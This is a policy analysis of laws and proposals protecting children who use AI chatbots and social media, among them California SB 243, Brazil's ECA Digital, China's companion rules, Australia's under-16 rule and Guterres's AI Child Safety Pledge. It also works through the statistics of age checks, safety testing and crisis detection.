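The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, the bill applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available, not just its developer. These operators must have a protocol for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

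No regulator collects fines under the law. According to the Daily Journal, a person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Operators don't have to report their crisis referrals until July 2027, so for the first 18 months there will be no official figures on whether the law works.

New York's law took effect in November 2025, two months before California's. It requires a suicide protocol and reminders every three hours for all users, and the state's attorney general enforces it. California's law was the first to include protections tailored to minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

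The main federal children's privacy law protects only those under 13. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to hand over information about companion chatbots and children, but for a study, not a prosecution. A month later, senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks if Congress passes it.

Congress could also override state laws with a federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI regulation. That December President Trump issued an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking for a federal bill to override them. He asked for the bill to spare state laws on child safety, but made no such exception for the lawsuits. Lawyers could also dispute whether a rule for chatbots that adults use too counts as a child safety law.

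### Brazil, China, India and Australia

Brazil's Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents, or ECA Digital, covers any digital service that is aimed at under-18s or that they are likely to use, wherever the company is based (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025). Legalmondo's *Brazil’s New Digital Child Protection Law* (2026) says this includes AI tools. Companies must build in safety and make high privacy settings the default, and their duties increase with the risk. The grace period ended on 17 March 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Enforcement of Brazil’s ECA Digital introduces new obligations for companies* (2026). Data Privacy Brasil's *ECA Digital em prática* (2026) reports that a presidential decree the next day detailed duties the law had stated only in general terms, including duties on design.

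Few laws come closer to the brief's recommendations than Brazil's ECA Digital. But officials at the country's data protection agency have said they don't expect stricter enforcement until 2027, according to MLex's *Brazil's ANPD unlikely to enforce ECA Digital violations until 2027*.

China has legislated most directly on AI companions. Its rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover AI that simulates a human personality in continuous emotional interaction, according to the Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18 and need a parent's consent for children under 14. Providers must also file a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to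 Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

The Chinese government also lists national security as a purpose of the rules, and Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* classes one article as a user-identification requirement. Chinese teenagers may therefore be safer from manipulative AI companions but less able to confide in a chatbot anonymously. The rules are less than five months old, so it is too early to judge how regulators will apply them.

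India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 treats everyone under 18 as a child. From May 2027, companies will need verifiable consent from a parent before they process a child's data. They will also be barred from tracking children, targeting advertising at them, or processing data in ways likely to harm a child's wellbeing. The last of these bans could cover a manipulative chatbot. None of these duties apply yet because the government's rules of November 2025 gave companies 18 months to comply.

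Australia's enforceable industry codes explicitly cover companion chatbots, and since March 2026 they have required providers to keep sexual and self-harm material from minors. The country's online safety regulator had already sent legal notices to four of these companies in October 2025, asking how they protect children.

| Law | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on exploiting age | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
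| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Digital Services Act, ChatGPT's search function | January 2027 | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act, children's duties | July 2025 | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| New York companion law | November 2025 | $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, to the injured person |
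| Brazil's ECA Digital | March 2026 | 10% of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per violation |
| China's companion rules | July 2026 | No single maximum; depends on which other law the provider broke |
| India's data protection act, children's duties | May 2027 | ₹2 billion |
| Australia's industry codes | March 2026 | A$49.5 million |

For the EU and UK laws, the higher of the two figures applies where there are two.

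### A 14-year-old on her mother's account

Suppose a 14-year-old uses her mother's account with a general-purpose chatbot that can search the web and remembers past conversations. The company has the user's age on record as 43. Over a few weeks the girl tells the chatbot that she is skipping meals, that nobody at her new school talks to her and, one night, that she would rather not wake up. She also mentions that she just turned 14. Children fairly often borrow accounts this way. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites a British survey in which 9 per cent of children aged 9 to 16 had got round an age check by using someone else's account.

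In California, the company would owe her the crisis protocol if its chatbot counts as a companion, because it owes that to every user. The chatbot probably counts, because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and one that remembers her troubles and answers warmly can meet social needs. The break reminders and the protection from sexual material apply only if the company knows that she is a minor. A court would have to decide whether a company "knows" something that a user typed into a chat and no employee has read. In New York, she would get the reminders whether or not the company knew her age.

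In the EU, the company has had to make clear to every user since August 2026, including her, that they are talking to a machine. Data protection law also covers what she reveals about her health, because the rights belong to the person the data describes, not the account holder. But if the company thinks she is 43, it is unlikely to apply its safeguards for children. The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age would be hard to use here, unless the chatbot had exploited her loneliness to keep her talking. From January, OpenAI will have to assess the risks of ChatGPT's search function, which would include answers it gives her after looking up a crash diet. That duty probably won't cover conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search.

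British law makes a similar distinction between parts of her conversation. The Act covers a chatbot that searches, but its duties are less suited to replies that come from the model alone. The planned breaks for under-18s would not apply to her unless the company worked out her age.

Brazil's law suits her case best, because its duties apply to any service that minors are likely to use, whoever's name is on the account. If the company complied before enforcement tightens, safe default settings would protect her even if nobody knew she was using the service. In China, she is just too old for the parental consent rule. The ban on virtual partners covers her, but an all-purpose chatbot may not count as an emotional interaction service, and this one's records list the user as an adult. In India, the duties concerning children have not yet taken effect.

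Her protection therefore depends mostly on duties that a company owes to every user. Duties based on her age protect her only if the company detects it, and the tests of ChatGPT's teen version suggest that the company may not do so even if she tells the chatbot how old she is.

### Whether older laws are enough

Some companies and lawyers think there is little need for new law. *Children Online* (2026), by the British trade body techUK, says the UK already has one of the most comprehensive frameworks in the world for protecting children online. Consumer, privacy and product-liability law also applies to AI, even if it was not written with chatbots in mind.

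Authorities and families have used these older laws with some success. Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion app Replika in February 2023, partly because of the risk to minors, and fined its developer €5 million in 2025. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed Sewell Setzer's mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI. The company closed open-ended chat to minors that November, before California's law took effect. Eight state attorneys general are now suing OpenAI. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new product liability directive, which treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm.

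But most of these laws work only after someone has been hurt. The Italian block came early, but the fine took another two years. A family that sues over a defective chatbot has to show that the defect caused the injury, and the girl's mother would first have to find out that the conversations existed. Settlements end cases before a court decides what the law requires, so other developers learn little about the limits. General law is a useful backstop, and the threat of damages does change products. But unlike a duty to have a crisis protocol, general law doesn't specify before launch what a company must do when a child says she would rather not wake up.

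### Speech, innovation and haste

Critics of new rules also worry that hurried legislation would harm speech and innovation. On the day California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots' makers could rule out certain harms. He feared that the bill might lead to a total ban on minors' use of them. Citing free speech, American courts have blocked several state laws on minors' use of social media. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, and the Florida judge declined to hold at that early stage that it does.

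In Britain, the amendment behind the new power would let ministers change any provision of the Online Safety Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content, Tech Policy Press reported. This would be faster than passing a new Act each time, but would give Parliament less chance to examine the details. Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons argues that chatbots would need tailored rules, which would complicate a law that is already too prescriptive.

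Restrictions can also move children to less safe services. CMS reports that after Character.AI barred minors, several smaller developers set up services and advertised them on social media to attract the displaced teenagers. Such services are cheap to run and generally far less safe.

These objections are strong against bans and open-ended powers but much weaker against a narrow duty, such as a crisis referral or a reminder every three hours, which costs a developer little and doesn't stop anyone from discussing a lawful subject. The displaced teenagers are also a reason for rules to cover every operator, since Character.AI changed its own product and its rivals did not have to follow. However, small foreign companies that appear in a week and disappear in a month are the hardest for regulators to reach.

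The EU's Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so pupils whose exams an AI system marks will wait another 16 months for the safeguards. The delay was partly meant to make life easier for businesses, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, which reports that consumer groups thought the deal weakened key protections, while industry groups wanted more simplification.

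### The largest gap

For chatbots, the largest gap in these laws is their scope. The British Act, ChatGPT's search designation and California's rule about known minors are all poorly suited to a long private conversation with a child whom the company takes for an adult. Legislators wrote much of this law for public feeds, search results and users of known age. China and Australia have closed part of the gap by naming the product in their rules, though children can still use someone else's account. Enforcement may become the bigger weakness in 2027, when OpenAI's new EU duties and India's rules take effect and Brazil's regulator is due to become stricter.

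The brief's criticism of existing laws is too broad when applied to AI-generated sexual images of children. Britain and the EU both tightened their laws within a year of the Grok episode, and the remaining work is mostly finding offenders and getting the tools off the market. The criticism is also too broad about timing. The European Commission proposed its ban on AI that exploits children's age in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, although British ministers are still deciding how to cover chatbots that only talk.

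## Age limits compared with safer design

Many governments have responded to gaps in existing law by setting a minimum age for using a product. According to CADE, the UN department's brief cautions that age restrictions and age verification alone are unlikely to protect children adequately, and that they could create privacy risks or limit children's access to education and support. The department does not reject age limits, but it objects to relying on them while leaving the product unchanged.

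### Limits, checks and design

A minimum age sets who may use a service or hold an account. Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age, and a minimum age has little effect without it. Safety by design concerns how the service works for the people who use it. Any of the three can exist without the others. For example, large platforms barred under-13s for years while asking only for a date of birth, and a platform could make every account private by default without knowing its users' ages.

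If a country sets an age limit of 16 and does nothing else, a girl can't open an account until she turns 16, and then she gets the same ranked feed, autoplay and messages from strangers as a 40-year-old. The limit delays her exposure to these features, but only a change in design would alter what she is exposed to.

### How companies check age

Self-declaration is a box for a date of birth. It collects almost no personal data and proves nothing.

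In facial age estimation, the user takes a selfie, the software checks that a live person is in front of the camera, and a model trained on faces of known age estimates the person's age. The user doesn't have to give a name, and the supplier can delete the picture immediately, though users have to trust that it does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six products in 2024. The best was wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best product of 2014 on the same set of photographs. Errors were nearly always larger for women's faces. Yoti, a British supplier, reports an average error of little more than a year for teenagers, based on its own tests.

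Companies can also infer age from behaviour, such as whom a user follows and when they are online. This requires the kind of profiling that children's rights groups want to stop.

In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software looks for signs of forgery and compares the portrait with a selfie. The check is accurate if the document belongs to the user, but it creates a store of identity documents that thieves want. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers had obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor that handled disputes over age. The Internet Society's *Age Restrictions and Online Safety Policy Brief* (2025) advises governments not to require official identity documents, and to let websites learn only a user's age or age range. OHCHR, the UN human rights office, says people without formal documents need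 another way to prove their age.

A newer method is meant to be as accurate as checking documents without exposing the user's personal details. A trusted body checks the user's age once and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. When a platform asks whether the user is over 16, the phone sends a mathematical proof that the credential confirms it, without revealing a name or date of birth. *Child safety online*, Fegert and Melchior's July 2026 report as chairs of a European Commission expert panel, recommends this "zero-knowledge" approach and opposes processing biometric data to estimate age, which would seem to exclude face scans. The method doesn't verify who is holding the phone, so a child could still borrow an older brother's.

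### An average error of two years

An average error does not show how often a system misjudges people near the age limit. Suppose a face scan is wrong by two years on average, and its estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age. The table gives the share of people at each exact age whom the system would let through.

| True age | Pass mark 16, average error 2 years | Pass mark 16, average error 1 year | Pass mark 18, average error 2 years |
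|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12% | 1% | 2% |
| 14 | 21% | 6% | 6% |
| 15 | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| 17 | 66% | 79% | 34% |
| 20 | 94% | almost 100% | 79% |

If an age scan has a pass mark of 16, it admits about a third of those who have just turned 15 and wrongly refuses about a third of those who have just turned 17. Halving the scan's error keeps out nearly all 13-year-olds but still admits a fifth of 15-year-olds. Raising the pass mark to 18 stops more children, but two-thirds of 17-year-olds then have to prove their age another way, probably with a document. Stopping more children therefore tends to mean more identity checks for people who are old enough.

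A child can also try several platforms. If five platforms' errors were independent, a 14-year-old with a 21 per cent chance of passing each age check would have about a 70 per cent chance of getting into at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because different systems tend to overestimate the age of the same faces.

### Australia's under-16 rule

Australia has run the main test of an age limit. Since 10 December 2025, social media platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from holding accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considered the rule to cover Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalty, but companies at first risked fines of up to A$49.5 million. In June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum, according to Telecompaper's *Australia proposes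 stronger enforcement and higher penalties for U-16 social media law*. By October the regulator's guidance listed it as A$109.2 million, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026).

In August the press reported that more than eight in ten Australian teenagers were still on social media (for example, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study*, 2026). The figure comes from eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), a survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15, 336 of them 12 or younger. The researchers questioned the same children just before the rule began and again in March and April.

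| Measure | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Used a covered platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Had their own account on one | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents of social media users who didn't know their child used it | 23.3% | 33.3% |

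The 81.5 per cent includes children who watched without logging in, which the law allows. Much of this was YouTube use, since 73.6 per cent had used YouTube and only 34.6 per cent TikTok. The law regulates accounts, and the share of children with one fell by about a fifth. The survey had no comparison group, so some of the changes may have happened without the law.

Of the 357 children who still had an account, 50.2 per cent said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1 per cent that their account gave their age as 16 or above, and 18.2 per cent that an age check had wrongly estimated their age. (They could give more than one reason.) Only 7.4 per cent had used a VPN, software that makes a user appear to be in another country. When testers who had helped to design Australia's age-check regime opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16, nine of the ten platforms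 never asked for proof, according to *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A second study, *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 16 and compared those just under 16 with those just over. More than 85 per cent of the under-16s still used covered platforms, and the researchers found no clear jump in use at the cut-off. But they had planned the sample to detect a difference of 45 percentage points in daily use, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16, which is consistent with a moderate effect.

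Later figures are similar. In a market research survey six months after the rule took effect, 78 per cent of under-16s were using covered platforms, down from 84 per cent in 2025, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Most under-16s still accessing banned social platforms*. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, surveyed 1,050 children aged 12 to 15 and found that about two-thirds of those who had used social media before the rule still had access to an account. About 70 per cent of the children still using the sites said the rule was easy to get round, Newswav reported.

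The regulator blames the platforms, arguing that they have not yet done what the policy needs to work, so nobody can judge whether it helps children. The regulator has an interest in this explanation because it enforces the rule, but the independent tests of age checks support it. The law may share the blame, since it lets the companies choose the method. The platforms have urged caution about the early data, according to iTnews' *Social media firms urge caution on early Australia under-16 ban data*. In March, the regulator flagged Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube for possible enforcement, but in May it said it had not decided whether they were taking reasonable steps. EconoTimes notes that the regulator needs evidence about a company's measures, and that finding children on the platform isn't enough.

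The regulator's main findings at three months don't cover access to news. A child without an account can still watch a news clip on YouTube but can't follow an outlet on Instagram or ask a question under its posts. Because so many accounts are still open, there is little evidence yet of what children would lose. Reddit told Australia's High Court in November that the law amounts to a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026).

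### Arguments over a minimum age

The best argument for a legal limit is that families can't easily set one alone. A 12-year-old whose parents keep her off Snapchat misses the plans her friends make there, so each family gives in because the others have. Bursztyn and colleagues measured this effect among American college students in 2023. On average, the students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others stayed on it, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. In the Australian survey, fewer parents felt pressure to conform and fewer children thought those without social media were missing out, which suggests that even a badly enforced rule can ease the social pressure a little.

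Supporters also want to delay exposure until children are less vulnerable. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, an Australian study that followed adolescents from 12 to 18, linked more than two hours of daily use to a higher risk of severe depressive symptoms a year later, and estimated that the risk was greatest at 12 and 13. If that estimate is right, it supports a limit of 14 better than one of 16. However, the link may not be causal. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that broad reviews of the research have found only small associations.

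An age limit can also press companies to make their products safer. Fegert and Melchior would keep under-13s off social media and similar services until providers show that their products are safe, with exceptions for supervised and educational use. Providers could win back young users by improving their products. UN Geneva (2026) reported that Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office told companies to redesign their platforms or face ever more restrictive laws.

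Her superior, Volker Türk, nevertheless criticises bans, arguing that children can easily get round them and may move to riskier, less monitored services. UNICEF, in *Age restrictions alone won't keep children safe online* (2025), also warned that bans carry risks. Privacy advocates add that a platform can't identify under-16s without checking or profiling everyone else. The *Joint Declaration on the Right to Freedom of Expression* (2026), from the African Union's human rights commission (ACHPR), expresses concern that even well-meant bans may disproportionately restrict children's ability to express themselves and find information. In the Australian survey, 65.4 per cent of children said the rule had not affected them, and a small proportion found it harder to communicate or felt less connected. Stricter enforcement would presumably increase both the benefits and these losses.

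Courts have disagreed about such laws, partly because the laws differ. France's Constitutional Council struck down a social media ban for under-15s in August 2026. It objected that the law did not distinguish between types of service or consider a child's maturity and family situation, according to Collings (2026) in *French Top Court Gets It Right, Strikes Down Social Media Ban*. In October, a US appeals court let Florida enforce a law that keeps under-14s off platforms with addictive features. The court held that the law does not regulate content, according to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026). A limit tied to particular features therefore seems easier to defend than one that covers all social media.

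Other governments are going ahead with age limits. In June Britain announced plans to stop platforms from serving under-16s, and Indonesia has already adopted a ban. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, proposed barring under-13s from social media, online games and chatbots, according to ABC News' *EU chief proposes bloc-wide social media ban for kids under 13* (2026). A day earlier, Scott (2026) had reported in *Von der Leyen Moves to Lock Down Social Media for Under-15s* that staged limits up to age 15 were expected.

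### Evidence for safer design

The UN department, Türk's office and the Commission's panel all want companies to change the products themselves. Typical measures are private accounts by default, no autoplay, and limits on who can contact a child. These measures rely on most people keeping the settings they are given. When Instagram tested private accounts for new teenage users in 2021, eight in ten kept the setting, according to the company.

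Schaffner and colleagues at the University of Chicago turned off autoplay for a group of American Netflix users, who then watched less per day and in shorter sessions. The study had only 76 participants, all adults. Some of the best evidence for limits on contact comes from Meta's reluctance to introduce them. According to court filings by families and schools suing Meta, its staff calculated in 2020 that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year if it made teenagers' accounts private. Meta did not do so for all teenagers until 2024. None of this shows that safer defaults improve children's mental health, but nobody has shown that age limits do either.

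Critics object that companies will choose weak forms of safer design if the choice is left to them. In 2023 TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could extend by entering a passcode. Internal documents made public in a Kentucky lawsuit showed that the tool had cut average use in tests from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. In 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, and academic researchers tested 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers and judged that only eight worked fully. Meta said their report misrepresented its tools.

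Legal duties can produce more safety changes than voluntary promises. Researchers at the London School of Economics counted 128 child safety and privacy changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. The largest number came in 2021, when Britain began to enforce a design code for children's data. But counting announcements gives TikTok's passcode the same weight as a private account. So a regulator would do better to set a target for an outcome, such as the share of 13-year-olds who receive messages from strangers, and have an outsider measure it.

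A platform that reserves safer design for children also has to know which users are children. Fegert and Melchior suggest that where a safe version exists, everyone should start with it and prove their age to turn on adult features. Mistakes about age would then do less harm. In Australia, a child the platform never checks keeps an ordinary adult account. Under their approach, that child would have the safe version, and an adult mistaken for a child would only lack adult features until the mistake was corrected.

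### Whether age limits suit chatbots

Von der Leyen's proposal treats chatbots much like social media, and the panel's under-13 limit covers AI companions. OHCHR is more selective, saying in its guidelines that age limits should target clearly identified harms and that concerns about chatbots may justify either an age limit or a change to particular features.

The argument that families are trapped by one another's choices is weaker for chatbots than for social media. A girl who stays off a companion app doesn't miss her friends' conversations, so her parents can refuse it without waiting for other parents. Homework is an exception if her classmates are getting help from chatbots and she isn't. eSafety has so far found no significant change in how often children use chatbots under Australia's rule, though too few had lost their social media accounts for this to be a good test of whether the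 rule pushes children towards chatbots.

A chatbot user may also need urgent help. Suppose a 12-year-old types at two in the morning that she has swallowed her mother's tablets. If the system infers from the conversation that she is under the age limit and closes her account, it leaves her alone in an emergency. Asking for a selfie to check her age would waste time she may not have. The chatbot should tell her to call an ambulance and wake an adult, and keep replying until someone is with her. It doesn't need to check her age first, because a 40-year-old who had taken the same tablets would need the same reply.

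Age checks make more sense for features that adults may reasonably want and children don't need, such as romantic role-play. A company can keep these off until a user proves their age, and an adult who is wrongly refused loses little. Crisis help can't depend on an age estimate that OpenAI says may take two weeks. Knowing the user's age would not be enough either, since chatbots in the SAFE-Teen simulations often missed indirect signs of suicide risk even when told the user was a teenager.

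## Guterres's AI Child Safety Pledge and the call for global rules

On 6 July 2026 António Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for companies whose AI systems children can use. The pledge would put the duties on those companies and, unlike an age limit, would let children keep using AI. It is far shorter than any of the national laws, so it is easy to support but leaves a lot unsettled.

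### The speech in Geneva

Guterres was opening the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and children took up only a small part of his speech. Guterres passed on three warnings from a new scientific report: AI is developing faster than institutions can adapt, a handful of companies and countries control the most advanced systems, and machine-made lies can now persuade as well as the truth. His four priorities were safety, human rights, help for developing countries, and openness about AI's environmental footprint. Under safety he announced the pledge. Its three rules apply to every AI system that children are able to use:

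- "Prove it is safe": companies must put each system through "child-specific safety testing", with independent oversight, before they release it.
- "Zero tolerance for sexual abuse": companies must stop their AI from making sexual images of children, and must "detect, report and remove" any that exist.
- "Never leave a child in crisis alone": if a child seems distressed, the system must "stop" and put the child in touch with a person who can help.

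He did not name an overseer, define a passing result or explain what would happen to a company that broke its promise.

Taken literally, the pledge covers almost every public chatbot, because a child can use one on a parent's phone. In November, after a summit on childhood in Paris, the French presidency reported narrower commitments to test and evaluate AI tools "intended for children" before children use them (Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026)). That wording clearly covers a homework app for ten-year-olds, but it might not cover a general-purpose chatbot, even if millions of children use it.

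### Proving that a system is safe

Guterres justified the testing rule by comparing AI with medicines, which he said never reach a child until they are "proven safe", and with toys, saying that "we test" every one. Both comparisons overstate how strict the existing systems are. Doctors have long given children medicines tested only on adults. The United States began to require studies in children for many new drugs in 2003, and the EU did so in 2007, but prescribing without such studies is still common. Regulators also approve drugs when the benefits outweigh the risks, so an approved drug can still cause harm. Laboratories test samples of a toy model, not every toy. Many manufacturers in the EU can check their own toys against published standards, while the United States made independent testing compulsory in 2008, after companies had recalled millions of toys, many of them for lead paint.

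The comparison with medicines supports making the manufacturer show, before sale, that a product is acceptably safe, but it is less useful for deciding how the manufacturer should show this. Every tablet in a packet contains the same dose, and a company that changes the formula may need new approval. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, its developer may update it every few weeks, and nobody can test every conversation a child might have with it.

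Suppose an independent laboratory runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.001. At 95 per cent confidence, the laboratory can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 failures per million conversations. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show it. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 conversations without a failure.

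Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the tests are independent and resemble children's real conversations. If the 3,000 tests were 30 versions of each of 100 situations, and all versions of a situation passed or failed together, the laboratory would effectively have only 100 results. The limit would then be about 3 per cent, or 30,000 failures in a million conversations. SAFE-Teen has this problem to some degree, because all its simulated conversations were built from 106 situations.

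Medicine has the same difficulty with rare harms. The US regulator licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, in 1998 after about 10,000 infants received it in trials. The manufacturer withdrew it the next year, when it emerged that roughly 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous bowel obstruction. The makers of its two replacements each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants, and health authorities kept watching for the problem afterwards.

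An AI company could do something similar by releasing a new version to a small share of teenagers, having outsiders check a sample of conversations, and reporting serious failures. The pledge calls for tests before release but doesn't cover monitoring afterwards, which is probably more important for rare harms. The pledge also needs to specify an acceptable failure rate. A regulator might accept one wrong date in every hundred history answers, but would want instructions for self-harm to be thousands of times rarer.

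Tests are much better at showing that a product is unsafe than at proving that it is safe. A few hundred good tests would be enough to reveal gaps as wide as those between models in SAFE-Teen. A rule that kept the worst products away from children could therefore do a lot of good, even if nobody could prove that the remaining products were safe.

Companies have reasons to avoid testing. At a UNICEF workshop on the sidelines of the Geneva meeting, 27 experts, including people from 14 businesses, discussed how to put children's rights into practice. Some said that testing takes time and resources, can delay a launch, and may expose a company to legal claims or bad publicity. Thorough testing produces a record of a product's faults, which plaintiffs could use in a lawsuit. Participants suggested rewarding good testing with a credible label or certificate. They also wanted a global baseline,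 but found that countries define harmful content differently, and one participant questioned the definition of a child.

### Sexual images and the law on testing

Several companies had already promised much of what the zero-tolerance rule requires. In April 2024, companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI adopted principles that the non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human had written against AI-made abuse images (The Star's *Tech giants agree to child safety principles around generative AI* (2024)). xAI, the developer of Grok, was not an original signatory.

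Checking whether a company keeps such a promise can break criminal law. Testers usually assess a safeguard by typing hundreds of requests designed to get round it and seeing what the system produces. But in Britain, the United States and many other countries, making or possessing a sexual image of a child is a crime, and the law can cover AI-generated images. A tester who gets past the safeguard may therefore commit the offence it was meant to prevent, even if the company has given its staff permission to run the test.

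Testers can partly assess a system without making an illegal image. They can check whether it blocks a request before generating anything. They can also test separately whether a model produces sexual images of adults and ordinary pictures of children, because a model that can do both can probably combine them. Under the 2024 principles, developers should keep the two kinds of material apart in training data to address this risk. But none of these checks shows how the complete system responds to a determined attacker.

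To remove the obstacle, the British government proposed in November 2025 that ministers should be able to authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test models for this ability under strict safeguards. The proposal was an amendment to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act. It would let testers look for the fault before release, when the developer can still fix it easily. US federal law had no comparable exemption at the time.

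The UN Joint Statement of November 2025 overlooks this problem. ITU's text asks states to make AI-generated abuse material a crime and asks companies to carry out "adversarial testing", meaning deliberate attacks on their own systems, but it does not propose an exemption for testers. A state that passed the criminal law without one could discourage the testing.

The pledge is also easier for some developers to meet than for others. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can scan every picture before the user sees it. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't see what people make with their copies or take the copies back, so it has to put safeguards in place before publication, starting with the training data. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B, a public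 dataset that developers had used to train image generators.

The duty to "detect, report and remove" also has limits. Platforms find known abuse images by matching their digital fingerprints against a shared list, but a newly generated picture isn't on the list, so software has to classify it by its content, and it makes mistakes. In 2021 Google's systems flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his toddler for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google kept his account closed. Zero tolerance is a sensible rule for what a company's own product may generate, but applying it to every user's private photographs would require a human check and a way to appeal.

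### Connecting a child in crisis to a person

Crises are rare compared with ordinary conversations, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose children have a million conversations with a chatbot and 1 in 1,000 involves a crisis. A detector that catches 95 per cent of those 1,000 crises would find 950 and miss 50. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,000 conversations, it would raise 9,990 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in eleven would be real.

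The company can make the detector stricter or more sensitive, but each change has a drawback. The second and third rows of the table show two invented alternatives.

| Detector | Crises found | Crises missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Finds 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| Finds 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |

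The assumed crisis rate is plausible. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, though that figure includes users of all ages and counts users rather than conversations. The 95 per cent detection rate may be too high, because chatbots in the SAFE-Teen simulations often missed indirect signs of suicide risk.

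How much the errors matter depends on what "stop" means. For the 950 children whose crisis the detector finds, a trained person who joins within a minute would probably help a great deal. But if the chatbot only shows a telephone number and goes silent, a child who has finally spoken up gets no reply and may not call. Many countries have no free helpline that answers all night. The chatbot should stop any other activity, such as role-play or homework, but keep replying until a person has taken over.

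The rule doesn't help the 50 children whose crises the detector misses, because it takes effect only when a crisis is detected. They are protected only if the chatbot's ordinary replies are safe, so a crisis detector can't replace careful training.

The 9,990 false alarms might include a pupil writing about *Romeo and Juliet*, a teenager quoting a song, and a girl asking how to support a friend. If the chatbot adds a short note with a helpline number, these users lose a few seconds. If it ends the conversation, they lose its help and learn to avoid certain words, which would make real crises harder to detect. An automatic call to parents or the police would be worse, especially for a teenager who has told the chatbot something that isn't safe to say at home.

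Sending every alarm to a counsellor would also take counselling time away from children in danger. If a counsellor spends 45 minutes with each child in crisis and ten minutes on each false alarm, the real crises would take about 710 hours and the false alarms 1,665.

A second check can reduce the counsellors' load. The chatbot could show helpline details at every alarm and then ask a direct question. If the answers confirmed 90 per cent of the real crises and 5 per cent of the false alarms, counsellors would receive 855 real cases and about 500 false ones. The second check would miss 95 children in crisis, but they would at least have seen the helpline details and could keep talking to the chatbot. This seems a better reading of the pledge than ending the conversation at the first sign of distress.

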